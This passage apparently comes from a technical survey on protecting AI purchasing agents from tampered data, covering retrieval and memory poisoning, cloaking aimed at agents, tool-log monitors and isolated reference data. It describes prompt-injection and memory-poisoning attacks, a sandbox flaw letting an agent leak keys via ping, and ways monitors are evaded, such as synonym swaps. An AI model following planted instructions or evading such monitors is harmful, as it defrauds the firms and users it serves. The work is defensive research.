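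$$\lVert (z + a) - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} + (a - Hc) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, and lowering the threshold doesn't help.

For example, in a made-up grid with two unknowns, meter A reads $x_1$, meter B reads $x_2$, and meter C reads the difference $x_1 - x_2$. The true readings are 10, 4 and 6. If an attacker changes only A to 13, no state fits all three readings, because 13 − 4 isn't 6, and the residual rises from 0 to about 1.7. If the attacker also changes C to 9, the three readings fit together again and the control centre concludes that $x_1$ is 13. In the formula, $c = (3, 0)$ and $a = (3, 0, 3)$.

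The attacker needs to know $H$ and to alter the right readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy, but note that a commercial map of the North American grid already contained much of the necessary information. An attacker who controls at least $m - n + 1$ meters (two of the three in the small example) can always construct such an attack.

Far fewer meters may be enough in a real grid. Liu and colleagues simulated a test grid with 1,122 meters, using a simplified linear model of the power flows. In most cases, an attacker needed only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable. An attacker who accepted any error and picked the weakest point needed four. But an attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters had only about a 60% chance of success.

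### Defences against consistent false data

The proof also suggests which meters to protect. The false data has to be zero at every meter the attacker can't change. If the protected meters alone are enough to work out the whole state, the only solution is $c = 0$, so no hidden error is possible. This takes at least as many protected meters as unknowns, and a set of that size may still not determine the state. In the small example, protecting A and B is enough, but protecting only B doesn't help because the attack on A and C doesn't change B.

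Independent measurements can help in the same way. Engineers have added phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, to give the control centre more readings to compare. But a new meter only adds another row to $H$, so the same proof applies if the attacker can alter that meter too.

Physical evidence from outside the meter network is harder to alter along with the meter data. Hatami and colleagues give the example of mains hum, the faint trace that the power supply leaves in audio and video recordings, which can help confirm a recording's time and place. This check needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is too slow for a protective relay that works on a 4-millisecond cycle, although an operator could use it to verify a recorded command.

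Defenders can also use a test signal, such as a small random change to the grid's controls, and check whether the readings show the expected response. Replayed or invented readings won't show it. False data added to live readings can still pass, because the live readings contain the genuine response.

Changing $H$ deals with that problem until the attacker learns the new $H$. Suppose the operator adjusts a power line so that meter C now reads twice the difference. An attacker who still adds 3 to A and C leaves a mismatch, because C should have risen by 6.

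### Fact-checking retrieved documents

Text has no equation like $z = Hx + e$, so an agent has to look for contradictions between documents. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) proposes that agents do this with automated fact-checking. The agent picks the claims worth checking, searches for evidence, assesses the sources, decides what to believe and explains its decision to the user.

Schlichtkrull tested part of this process on 19 models, using 60 invented scenarios about finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some runs added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The means below weight all 19 models equally.

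| Extra information | Misleading documents passed on, mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62–98% |
| Refutation | 39% | 3–77% |
| Warning about the source | 15% | 0–50% |
| Both | 5% | 0–32% |

The warning about the source worked better than the refutation. This suggests provenance is useful, since an agent has to know where a document came from before it can look up the source's reputation. Without extra information, the models passed on about 98% of the documents promoting useless products, a discouraging result for a purchasing agent.

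These figures show how well models use good evidence when they have it. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source descriptions himself, so the agents didn't have to find them. He reports that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 judged only 60 to 65% of real claims correctly, and that attackers can also plant false evidence for a fact-checker to find. The test also included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

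### Agreement among passages

Other defences compare the passages a search returns. RobustRAG answers the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers, so a single false passage can't influence how the model reads the rest. TrustRAG, which *RAGSentinel* (2026) also describes, groups passages by meaning to find and remove suspicious clusters, then compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge.

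*PRA-RAG* (2026) states the assumption behind its version precisely. It considers every possible group of $n$ passages out of the $K$ that the search returned. If at most $\varepsilon$ passages are false, more than half of these groups must contain no false passage:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With ten passages, this condition allows four false ones if each group contains one passage, two if each contains two, and one if each contains three. The limit falls because a false passage corrupts every group that includes it. The POTEMKIN experiments sometimes replaced five of ten passages, which would break the condition for every group size.

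*PRA-RAG* argues that planting so many false passages in a database would be too expensive for an attacker. That may be true of a large, well-kept database, but it is less convincing for an obscure topic on the open web, where the attacker may have very few genuine pages to outnumber.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) examines data voids, which are topics on which little or no reliable material exists, such as a food supplement with an invented name. The researchers created 56 data voids, published one page of their own for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, usually as a cited source. The figure was 42.3% for pages on websites that search engines could find more easily. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content that they cited or used.

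Sceptical questions gave little protection. The experiment assumes that the user already knows the invented name and asks about it, and it counts a page's appearance as a success even if the user isn't convinced. Still, a purchasing agent could easily be in the same position. If a supplier invents a chair brand, every page about it may come from the supplier.

### Whether the sources are independent

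Several agreeing sources may be no better evidence than one if they share an origin. If two price comparison sites copy a €95 price from the same data company, an agent that checks the company and both sites finds the same price in all three, but an attacker can alter them all by changing the company's figure.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count sources by asking how many separate organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. A national sanctions list that copies a United Nations entry adds nothing to this count, because corrupting the UN entry removes both. The number of independent sources, $N$, determines what a comparison can achieve against an attacker who controls $k$ of them:

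- If at least one source is honest, requiring all of them to agree will prevent the agent from accepting a false value. But a single false source can stop the purchase.
- If $N > 2k$, the agent can also recover the true value. It takes three sources to outvote one false source and five to outvote two.

Pandey and colleagues then measured how often real data meets these conditions. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, about 25% had two or more independent sources, and about 15% had three or more. None of 450 packages from npm, a public library of software components, had three. For some packages that seemed to have three, GitHub held two of the records, so one break-in there could forge both. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers could not trace every case of copying.

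The sanctions figures are discouraging because official lists are unusually well documented, while other data may have too few sources for a vote. A supplier's bank account number, for example, may appear only on the supplier's own invoices. Pandey and colleagues also point out that the same language model usually reads every source. If it misreads them all in the same way, they can appear to agree when they don't.

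Wrongly assuming that two checks fail independently makes them look far more reliable together than they are. Suppose each check accepts 10% of false pages. If their errors are independent, only 1% of false pages pass both. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) warns that this calculation is too optimistic when one attacker controls both inputs, such as a web page's code and a screenshot of the same page. Up to 10% of false pages could then pass both checks.

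Colluding sources can even look more reliable than honest ones. In an experiment in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), several sources repeated the same uninformative statements. A majority vote gave that group the highest reliability scores because its members always agreed. The paper's alternative, which rewards informative answers instead of agreement, gave them very low scores. But the colluding sources in this experiment said nothing useful, which is an easier case than sources that tell the same convincing lie.

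### Fetching the same page another way

A website can also send different pages to different visitors, which is called cloaking when the purpose is to deceive. Scam sites have used it for years to show search engines a harmless page and people the scam. A seller could similarly show an AI purchasing agent a price or description that no human customer sees.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) shows how easily a website can give AI agents different data from what people see. SPLX put five invented job applicants' CVs online and asked the Atlas browser agent to score them. The server recognised the agent by its user-agent header, a line in which a browser identifies itself, and sent it an inflated version of one CV. That version scored 88 out of 100 and came first, while the version that people saw scored 26 and came last. The other four scores stayed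 the same. This was a small demonstration by a company that sells AI security.

The obvious check is to fetch the page again as a different kind of visitor and compare the two versions. But untampered pages also differ, because sites adapt them to phones, countries and individual customers.

The most thorough test of this approach predates today's AI agents. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues bought ten cloaking programs on underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188, to find out how they recognised visitors. They then fetched 94,946 pages with 11 different browser profiles, including desktop computers, phones and a simple robot on home, mobile and data-centre networks. A classifier compared the versions' text, structure, appearance, topics and redirects, and separated cloaking from legitimate differences with 95.5% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.9%.

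They also ran the classifier on 135,577 search results and advertisements for products that scammers favour, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. It classified 11.7% of the top search results and 4.9% of the advertisements as cloaking against Google's crawler. The rates for ordinary products are probably much lower.

It isn't clear how well this classifier would do on pages aimed at AI agents. A hidden scam usually changes most of the page, while a false price can differ from the real one by a single digit. A firm could compare the price field directly, but it would need to make both requests at almost the same time so that a real price change doesn't look like cloaking.

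The second visitor also has to look like a person to the website. Changing the user-agent header would have been enough against SPLX's server, but websites can recognise agents in other ways. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists automation software, unnatural mouse movements and forms filled in instantly among the signs. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) compared seven browsing agents with people on three tasks and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements set each agent apart. His detector recognised all seven, while Cloudflare's commercial detector recognised one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in telling agents, crawlers and people apart on a test website.

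These detectors have legitimate uses, such as blocking unwanted data collection. But a dishonest seller could use the same signs to send the false page to both of the firm's visitors, so the comparison would show no difference. A request through an employee's normal browser would be much harder to recognise. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested a similar approach, in which real users' browsers would report what they receive, but noted that it raises privacy concerns.

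### Anomaly scores for memory

Some defences check each memory entry before the agent saves it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses the fact that a malicious entry works only if the agent retrieves it later. The entry therefore has to resemble the requests that the attacker wants to influence. MEMSAD measures how similar each new entry is to the agent's recent requests and rejects it if the similarity $s$ is unusually high:

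$$s > \mu + \kappa\sigma$$

This is the threshold test again, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ calculated from ordinary entries and $\kappa$ set to 2. Gowda tested it on 1,000 invented memories and three published attacks. It detected 40% of the malicious entries from MINJA, 20% from InjecMEM and none from AgentPoison, with no false positives. AgentPoison relies on a special phrase in the user's request. Detection rose to 100% when Gowda calibrated the test on requests containing that phrase, but a real defender might not have such requests.

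In the paper's main result, a combination of methods detected all three attacks 100% of the time with no false positives. One of the methods was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the wording of every legitimate entry. The watermark also detected 100% by itself, so the combined result isn't much evidence that the anomaly score works. Gowda notes that watermarking fails if the agent automatically saves entries by a route the defender doesn't control.

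Gowda proves that gradually making a malicious entry less similar to the requests, and so less suspicious, also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. But the proof doesn't cover replacing whole words. Swapping four or five words per entry for synonyms let 80 to 100% of the malicious entries through, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. For InjecMEM, detection fell from 20% to zero. A version of MEMSAD that also compares sequences of letters detected 60% of the original InjecMEM entries and 40% of the reworded ones.

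A more basic problem is that similarity measures how closely an entry's topic matches the request, not whether the entry is true. A note with the chair supplier's correct account number should resemble a payment request just as closely as a note with the attacker's number.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a test that flags a memory when its score falls unusually far below the average for all memories. Each flag adds to the memory's suspicion score, which fades again while the memory's scores stay normal. This could catch a memory that is slightly odd many times, but not one that always stays within the threshold. After harmful behaviour has occurred, *MemAudit* (2026) estimates which memories caused it, combines this estimate with a search for anomalies, and ranks the memories for removal.

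Comparing the content of a new memory with older ones may be more useful for payments. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to give every memory a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" and suppliers or contacts new to the agent raise the score, and payment details get extra weight. If a new memory contradicts an existing one, the program holds it until the user confirms it. The program would therefore hold a false account number if the agent already had the supplier's real one. But if the false number arrives first, the program will hold the real number instead.

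## Comparing the agent's actions with normal runs

When a firm has no reference value to check incoming data against, it can use a monitor to compare the agent's actions with those in earlier runs it trusts. This works because tampered data does harm only if it changes what the agent does. The monitor reads the log of tool calls, including their order, their arguments (the values passed to a tool, such as a recipient and an amount) and sometimes the source of each argument.

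This strategy assumes that tampering changes the pattern of the agent's actions and that this pattern is stable enough in normal runs for the change to show.

### Testing the premises on the purchasing agent

Suppose the chair's real rating is 2.9 and an attacker changes it to 4.3. With the true rating, the agent would have read the catalogue page, the reviews and the price feed, then told the employee that the chair didn't qualify. Instead, it places the order. The tampering has changed the agent's behaviour from one normal pattern to another. The order goes to the usual supplier for a plausible amount, and unless the monitor has the true rating, it can't detect that the agent should have stopped.

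Other kinds of tampering leave more evidence:

| Tampering | Effect on the log | Can the monitor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to email files to a stranger | An extra call to an outside recipient | Yes |
| False account number | The usual calls, with a new account | Only if it checks arguments or their sources |
| False rating | The same calls and arguments as a genuine order | No |

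The second premise holds for repeat orders from one supplier, which look much alike. It is weaker when an employee asks the agent to compare five shops or pay a new supplier. A first payment to an honest new supplier resembles a payment to an attacker with a fake invoice, because both go to an unfamiliar account number taken from an invoice.

Some attacks have a recognisable pattern. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examined attacks on memory in which the agent had to look up a stored fact before emailing data to the attacker. Other sessions rarely contained those two calls in that order. The pattern is visible only if the tool log records memory lookups, and an agent that looks up a colleague's address before emailing them would also match it.

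Research on ordinary failures also suggests that a bad outcome can leave a fairly normal log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that failed without any attack, mostly by giving up early. Its monitor measured how far the model's internal state was from its state in successful runs. The monitor ranked a failed run above a successful one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.6% for counting steps. For failures without any tool error, the monitor's figure was only 62.4%.

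### Three systems and their test attacks

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from logs of normal runs. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) classifies each action by the sources of its arguments and uses a language model for unclear cases. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a small model to read a whole run and locate the step where the attack entered.

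| Test | What the attacks used | Attacks detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic, familiar sequence of calls | False data from a tool | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| TraceAegis, clinic, unfamiliar sequence | Improper user requests and planted instructions | 94.0% | 3.3% |
| TraceAegis, procurement, familiar sequence | Misleading user requests | 86.7% | 7.0% |
| TraceAegis, procurement, unfamiliar sequence | Improper user requests and malicious tool responses | 100% | 7.0% |
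| Agent-Sentry, its own benchmark | Planted instructions | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent-Sentry, tasks from older benchmarks | Planted instructions | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| DriftNet | Planted instructions | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The TraceAegis rows are for the version using DeepSeek-V3, and their false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and accuracy. The datasets differ too much to rank the systems from this table.

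Only the top row tests false data alone. The other rows include planted instructions, which usually add actions that nobody requested, so high detection rates there are weak evidence that a method would catch a false rating or price.

### TraceAegis

TraceAegis needs only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls, which a firm can record at its network gateway. One of its two test agents helps patients at a clinic. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, sends the patient's symptoms to a tool that recommends departments, then gets a checklist from each recommended department. TraceAegis learns and applies its rules in four steps:

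1. A program sorts the tools into levels according to their order in normal logs. The keyword tool comes first, the recommendation tool second and the 18 department tools third. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
2. The program splits each log into shorter paths. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces one path to orthopaedics and one to psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each path and merges similar rules, for example "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
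4. For a new run, the program checks the order of the calls. If the order is acceptable, the language model checks whether the symptoms meet the rule for each department.

Each agent's dataset has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. In 150 of the clinic's abnormal runs, the recommendation tool returned the wrong department, such as psychiatry for back pain. In that example, the agent then fetched the psychiatry checklist, as it had for many other patients. The order of the calls was normal, but the department didn't match the symptoms.

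The next table compares five language models on these 150 runs, first judging the logs alone and then as part of TraceAegis. The last column is calculated from the published scores, which imply a test set of 300 normal runs.

| Model | False recommendations detected, model alone | False recommendations detected, TraceAegis | Normal runs flagged, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 137 | 108 |
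| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 149 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 142 | 47 |
| Qwen3 235B | 124 | 148 | about 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 113 | 148 | 10 |

The rules helped every model, but the false alarms varied more than tenfold. With Gemma, TraceAegis flagged over a third of the normal runs.

This is evidence that a log can reveal false data, but the number of calls alone might separate many of the false-data runs from the normal ones. In the clinic, false-data runs averaged 6.63 calls and normal runs 4.67. Liu and colleagues don't report how well a rule based only on the number of calls would do.

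The clinic is also an unusually favourable case, because symptoms and departments are related in a stable way that TraceAegis can learn from past runs. A chair's rating has no such relationship with its name or price. TraceAegis might learn that the purchasing agent orders chairs rated at least 4, but a false rating of 4.3 would satisfy that rule.

The procurement agent is closer to the purchasing example, but its familiar-sequence test didn't involve tampering. The experimenters told the agent in the user's request to send an order for a service to the equipment division. TraceAegis detected 130 of these 150 runs, so it can detect a mismatch between an item and a division, but the test doesn't show whether it can detect a false price.

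Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks that altered the agent's path. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test.

### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry checks each action before the agent carries it out. It builds a graph that links every argument to its source, which can be the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted tool. The source matters because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. For example, a user may ask the agent to email a colleague, or an attacker may plant an instruction to email the same person.

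The action then goes through up to three layers. A classifier uses 17 features of the graph, such as how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. Actions in between go to an allowlist, which approves values that appeared in earlier legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

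If the user says "pay the bill in this file" and the file contains a new account number, neither the classifier nor the allowlist can determine whether to accept the number. The language model checks how the number appears in the file. It should accept a number in an ordinary invoice and reject one in a sentence such as "use this account instead".

On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, which has 3,299 ordinary runs and 2,081 successful attacks, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. Using the model for every decision would have given similar accuracy but added about 2.4 seconds per run instead of 0.07. With an untuned prompt, the share of attacks the model handled correctly fell from 95.4% to 75.5%.

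The older benchmarks test the second premise directly. In Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, users usually state at least one sensitive value, such as the recipient's account. In the older tasks, all of these values are often in a file, as in "read this file and pay the bill". Such requests are legitimate, but a classifier trained on requests that state a value can misclassify them as attacks. Agent-Sentry blocked more than a third of the ordinary runs on the older benchmarks, including six of the shopping agent's 11.

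A simpler version with hand-written detectors blocked 20.9% of the ordinary runs in the same test. The version reported in the paper's abstract allowed 95.1% of ordinary runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but it had learned its rules from the same runs it was tested on. On runs it hadn't seen, it allowed 87.1% of ordinary runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

### Sources that the agent reports itself

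Agent-Sentry gets the source of each argument from the language model that runs the agent. Extra instructions tell the model to label each value in every tool call with its source and whether the model copied, derived or generated it. The firm doesn't have to change its tools, but a misled model could label an attacker's account number as coming from the employee.

Sequeira and Iqbal therefore check these reports. If a report lists a trusted source for a copied value, a program looks for the value in that source's text. The program also searches earlier untrusted responses for the value, whatever source the report lists, and treats any source it can't identify as unknown.

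These checks suit account numbers, which have to match exactly, but they can miss a review that influenced a purchase if the purchase details contain none of the review's wording. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the checks reduce but don't eliminate the dependence on the model's reports, and suggest using a separate model to track sources.

Sequeira and Iqbal also assume that retrieved content reaches the agent unaltered, so their design doesn't cover a proxy that changes a tool response in transit. An attacker can still write the content itself, and Sequeira and Iqbal say their system won't reliably block a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number. The system also doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's answer, such as a false summary of a product's reviews.

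### DriftNet

DriftNet analyzes a log after the run, so it can't stop a payment. An investigator can use its results to identify where the attack began and which later actions to reverse.

For each step, DriftNet uses a sentence encoder to turn the agent's stated reasoning and the tool's name, arguments and response into a list of numbers. It adds four features that show whether the agent used an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and sites. A small transformer then compares all the steps with one another. It estimates whether an attack succeeded and labels each step as normal, the entry point, a hijacked action or an attack that the agent resisted.

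The test set has 1,722 simulated runs, with tasks that don't appear in the training data. DriftNet detected 763 of 775 successful attacks and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of them. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent read a planted instruction but ignored it.

Reading the whole run helped DriftNet detect delayed attacks, in which the agent continued its task before obeying the attacker. DriftNet detected 93.2% of these, while a simpler classifier that counted steps, outside recipients and suspicious words detected only 17.1%. The simpler classifier detected 90.2% of attacks that took over the rest of the run.

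Still, one language model generated all the runs, and none is longer than 11 steps. Each run also belongs to an invented world with its own people and companies, and some worlds contain mostly attacks. The world alone was enough to classify 86.9% of test runs correctly. DriftNet reads the names in the text, so it may have learned to associate some worlds with attacks. That wouldn't explain how it finds the right step within a run.

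The 12 missed attacks left little evidence, and a false chair rating would leave just as little. In 11 of them, the hijacked agent acted only inside the user's own systems, for example by freezing a card or moving an email. In nine, the supposed entry point contained no readable instruction, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute at least partly to errors in the dataset.

### False alarms with high scores

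DriftNet scores each run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for flagging it. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove only two of its 14 false alarms, because the other 12 scored above 0.99. Lowering it to 0.12 would catch only one of the 12 missed attacks, and nine of the others scored below 0.01.

Six of the false alarms came from web tasks and six from coding. Opening an unfamiliar website, which a purchasing agent does all the time, looked like sending data to it. Routine work such as installing security patches resembled what an intruder might do.

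The scores are therefore a poor guide to which alarms an investigator can ignore. During training, they kept moving towards 0 and 1 after DriftNet's accuracy had stopped improving. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise users to treat the score as a yes-or-no decision, or to recalibrate it on separate data before using it to rank alarms.

High scores were roughly accurate on average in this test, since 98.2% of the flagged runs were attacks. But attacks made up 45% of the test set, and at a firm where they are rare, a much larger share of runs scoring 0.99 could be false alarms.

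### Attacks that develop over several sessions

An agent may not use false data planted in its memory until days later. A 2026 study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps by an agent with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, slow drift, and backdoors activated by a trigger.

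In an article that Stuff reprinted, the Regina researcher reports that slow drift and backdoors could escape evaluations that looked at one step at a time, because the effects appeared only in later interactions. Some agents also behaved more suspiciously at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A single normal result halfway through is therefore weak evidence that an attack has failed.

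The article supports monitoring over a longer period but gives no detection or false positive rates to show how well that would work. It describes the planted material sometimes as instructions and sometimes as information. Its main example, a note saying that a certain person's requests "have already been approved", is a false statement that works much like an instruction.

Other work supports the point about delay. *Hidden in Memory* describes false memories that stay dormant and affect several later conversations. Gao (2026) found in *MemPoison* that checks made when records are saved can admit some that seem harmless but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together or encounters a trigger.

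For the purchasing agent, the monitor would have to connect Monday's invoice with Friday's payment, although each session looks normal by itself. Keeping a longer log makes this possible but doesn't identify the memory responsible. One way to find it is to remove each retrieved memory in turn and rerun the task. As *DriftGuard* (2026) points out, this takes one rerun per memory.

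## Keeping authoritative data isolated as a reference

A monitor that compares a payment with earlier ones can easily miss a false account number. If the firm already holds the right number, an ordinary program can compare it with the one on the payment. But the comparison is useless if the attacker can also change the firm's copy, so the firm has to keep that copy where neither outsiders nor the agent can write.

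### Sandboxing the agent and sandboxing the data

Developers usually put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the software inside it can reach. The purchasing agent's sandbox might let it open marketplace pages and call the payment tool, but not read payroll files or contact unknown servers. This limits the damage a misled agent can do, but it doesn't reveal the tampering, because the agent uses the same permitted payment tool whether the €3,680 goes to the supplier or to an attacker.

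Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers but let the network command "ping" run without it. A planted instruction could make the agent read secret keys from a file and leak them through ping. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents got out of their isolated environment through shared infrastructure. A firm should therefore keep its authoritative data on machines that the agent doesn't use.

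Sandboxing the authoritative data isolates the data rather than the agent. The agent may still read a false account number in an email, but a program can detect that the number differs from the one in the reference copy.

An agent's memory doesn't work as a reference copy, because outside content can get into it. In one attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, an instruction in a document or on a website got into the Memories feature, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to protect trusted storage, since Memories was supposed to hold the user's preferences.

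### What to keep and who may change it

Two kinds of data are suitable for a reference copy: data the firm decides for itself, such as its spending limits, and data it has confirmed with someone who has the authority to set it, such as a supplier's bank details. Current market prices are unsuitable because they change too often to confirm by hand.

| Data | Who may change it | What they need first | Tampering it can reveal |
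|---|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers and their bank details | Accounts department | Confirmation from the supplier by phone | A false account number in an email, invoice or memory |
| Purchasing policies | Finance manager | A recorded decision | A planted document with a higher spending limit |
| A warehouse scale's correct reading for a 20 kg test weight | Maintenance technician | A new calibration | Altered readings, though a faulty scale looks the same |

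Five measures protect the copy:

- **Separate credentials.** Many agents run under an employee's login. If that employee can edit supplier records, the agent can too, so the agent needs its own account.
- **Read-only access.** The database should refuse changes from the agent's account and the payment tool's account. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to edit the records is not enough.
- **Versioned snapshots.** Each approved change creates a new version with a date and the approver's name, and the old version remains. If a change turns out to be false, the firm can find every payment that relied on it.
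- **Pinned hashes.** The payment tool's settings contain the hash of the approved snapshot, and the tool rejects any other file. An intruder who edits the snapshot would also have to change the settings, which a different administrator should control.
- **Confirmation through another channel.** If a change arrives by email, someone phones the supplier on a number the firm already had.

### New bank details in an email

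Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay for the 40 chairs when it finds an email about a new bank account. The account numbers in this example are invented.

1. The email comes from the supplier's address and gives an account ending in 8841. The agent accepts it.
2. The agent calls the payment tool with the supplier's number in the firm's records (217), the amount (€3,680) and the new account number.
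3. The tool looks up supplier 217 in the reference copy and finds an account ending in 3306.
4. The tool removes any spaces, compares the complete account numbers and finds that they differ.
5. It stops the payment and shows an employee both numbers, the source of the new one, and the date when someone last confirmed the old one.

The tool doesn't need to decide whether the email is genuine, which even a valid signature wouldn't prove.

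The tool could instead ignore the agent's number and always pay the stored account, much as MemLineage can replace a suspicious value with a trusted one. The supplier would get the money, but nobody would learn that the agent had read a false number. It is better for the agent to submit the number it found, because a mismatch with the stored account is evidence of tampering.

The tool should also take the supplier's number from the employee's approved order. Otherwise an attacker who is already an approved supplier could trick the agent into submitting the attacker's own supplier and account numbers, which would match.

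### Why the payment tool should compare the numbers

The language model could look up the supplier and compare the account numbers itself, but the email would be in its context. The email might contain a false statement that the firm's records are out of date, or a forged lookup result with the attacker's number. Choi and colleagues' false code check worked in a similar way. The model might also skip the lookup.

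The payment tool is ordinary code that compares the account number it receives with another, and text in the email can't make it skip a step. The tool is also the only way to move money, so the agent can't make a payment without the check.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this arrangement for agents in general. The model is treated as untrusted, and a separate program, called a reference monitor, checks every action against the firm's policy before the agent takes it. In *From Recon to Free Flights* (2026), Amit, a researcher at the security company Akamai, gives similar advice about a fictional travel agent. The booking tool should confirm that a payment's transaction number exists in the database rather than rely on the agent to determine whether the customer has paid.

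### When the reference copy is out of date

Companies sometimes change banks, so the supplier's email may be genuine. In that case, the payment tool finds the same mismatch as in the attack and stops a legitimate payment. Comparing the two numbers can't distinguish these cases, so an employee has to phone the supplier and, if the change is real, update the reference copy and release the payment.

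An outdated copy can also let a wrong payment through. Suppose the supplier closed its old account in March but nobody told the accounts department. If the agent takes the account number from last year's invoice, the number matches the reference copy and the tool sends the money to the closed account. The firm can reduce this risk by giving each entry an expiry date, after which somebody has to confirm it again.

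Sensors raise the same problem. A technician who replaces part of the warehouse scale may change its reading for the test weight, and accurate readings would then look altered when compared with the old value. The technician therefore has to record the new calibration before the scale goes back into use.

### Attacks on the update process

An attacker who can't change the reference copy can try to get an employee to change it. For example, the attacker emails the accounts department instead of the agent, and a clerk enters the attacker's account number in the reference copy. The payment tool then approves payments to the attacker and stops payments to the real supplier.

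Phoning the supplier to confirm new bank details prevents fraud only if the clerk already has the right number. An attacker may first ask the firm to update the supplier's phone number, wait a few weeks, then send new bank details and answer the confirmation call. Changes to contact details therefore need the same care as changes to bank details. For a new supplier, the clerk needs a phone number from somewhere other than the invoice, such as a signed contract.

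The firm can also require a second employee to approve each change, notify the supplier's old contact, and delay the first payment to a new account. These measures take time, but only when bank details change. The agent can report that an email contains a new account number, but it shouldn't be able to approve the change.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists "human weak link" among its security principles because users approve requests they don't understand and administrators grant too much access. An employee could easily approve "supplier update 217" without understanding it. Showing the old and new account numbers, who confirmed the change and how gives the second employee something to check.

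### Letting only narrow values through

A reference copy can protect existing data such as bank details, but it can't include product reviews written after the copy was made. The agent has to read this new material, which may contain planted instructions. Isolation can also help here, by keeping the original text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

FIDES can already restrict an isolated model's answer to yes or no. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a broader design. The privileged model, which chooses the agent's actions, can receive only four types of value from the isolated ("quarantined") model: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list written in advance. None of these can contain a sentence such as "send the files to this address". The designer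 also limits the length of any list of values, so an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

In their shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on both how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model gets the median scores and the number of reviews.

Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without this separation:

| Agent | Model | Attack success rate, before → after | Benign utility, before → after |
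|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a planted sentence can't pass through a numeric field. The separation had little effect on shopping and scheduling, but the bug-fixing agent lost 23 points. It received a category, file locations and line numbers instead of the bug report's text, and the wording of a report often matters for finding the fix.

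The shopping design protects against malicious reviewers but not against a malicious seller, because the privileged model still receives the rest of the product page as text, including any description the seller wrote.

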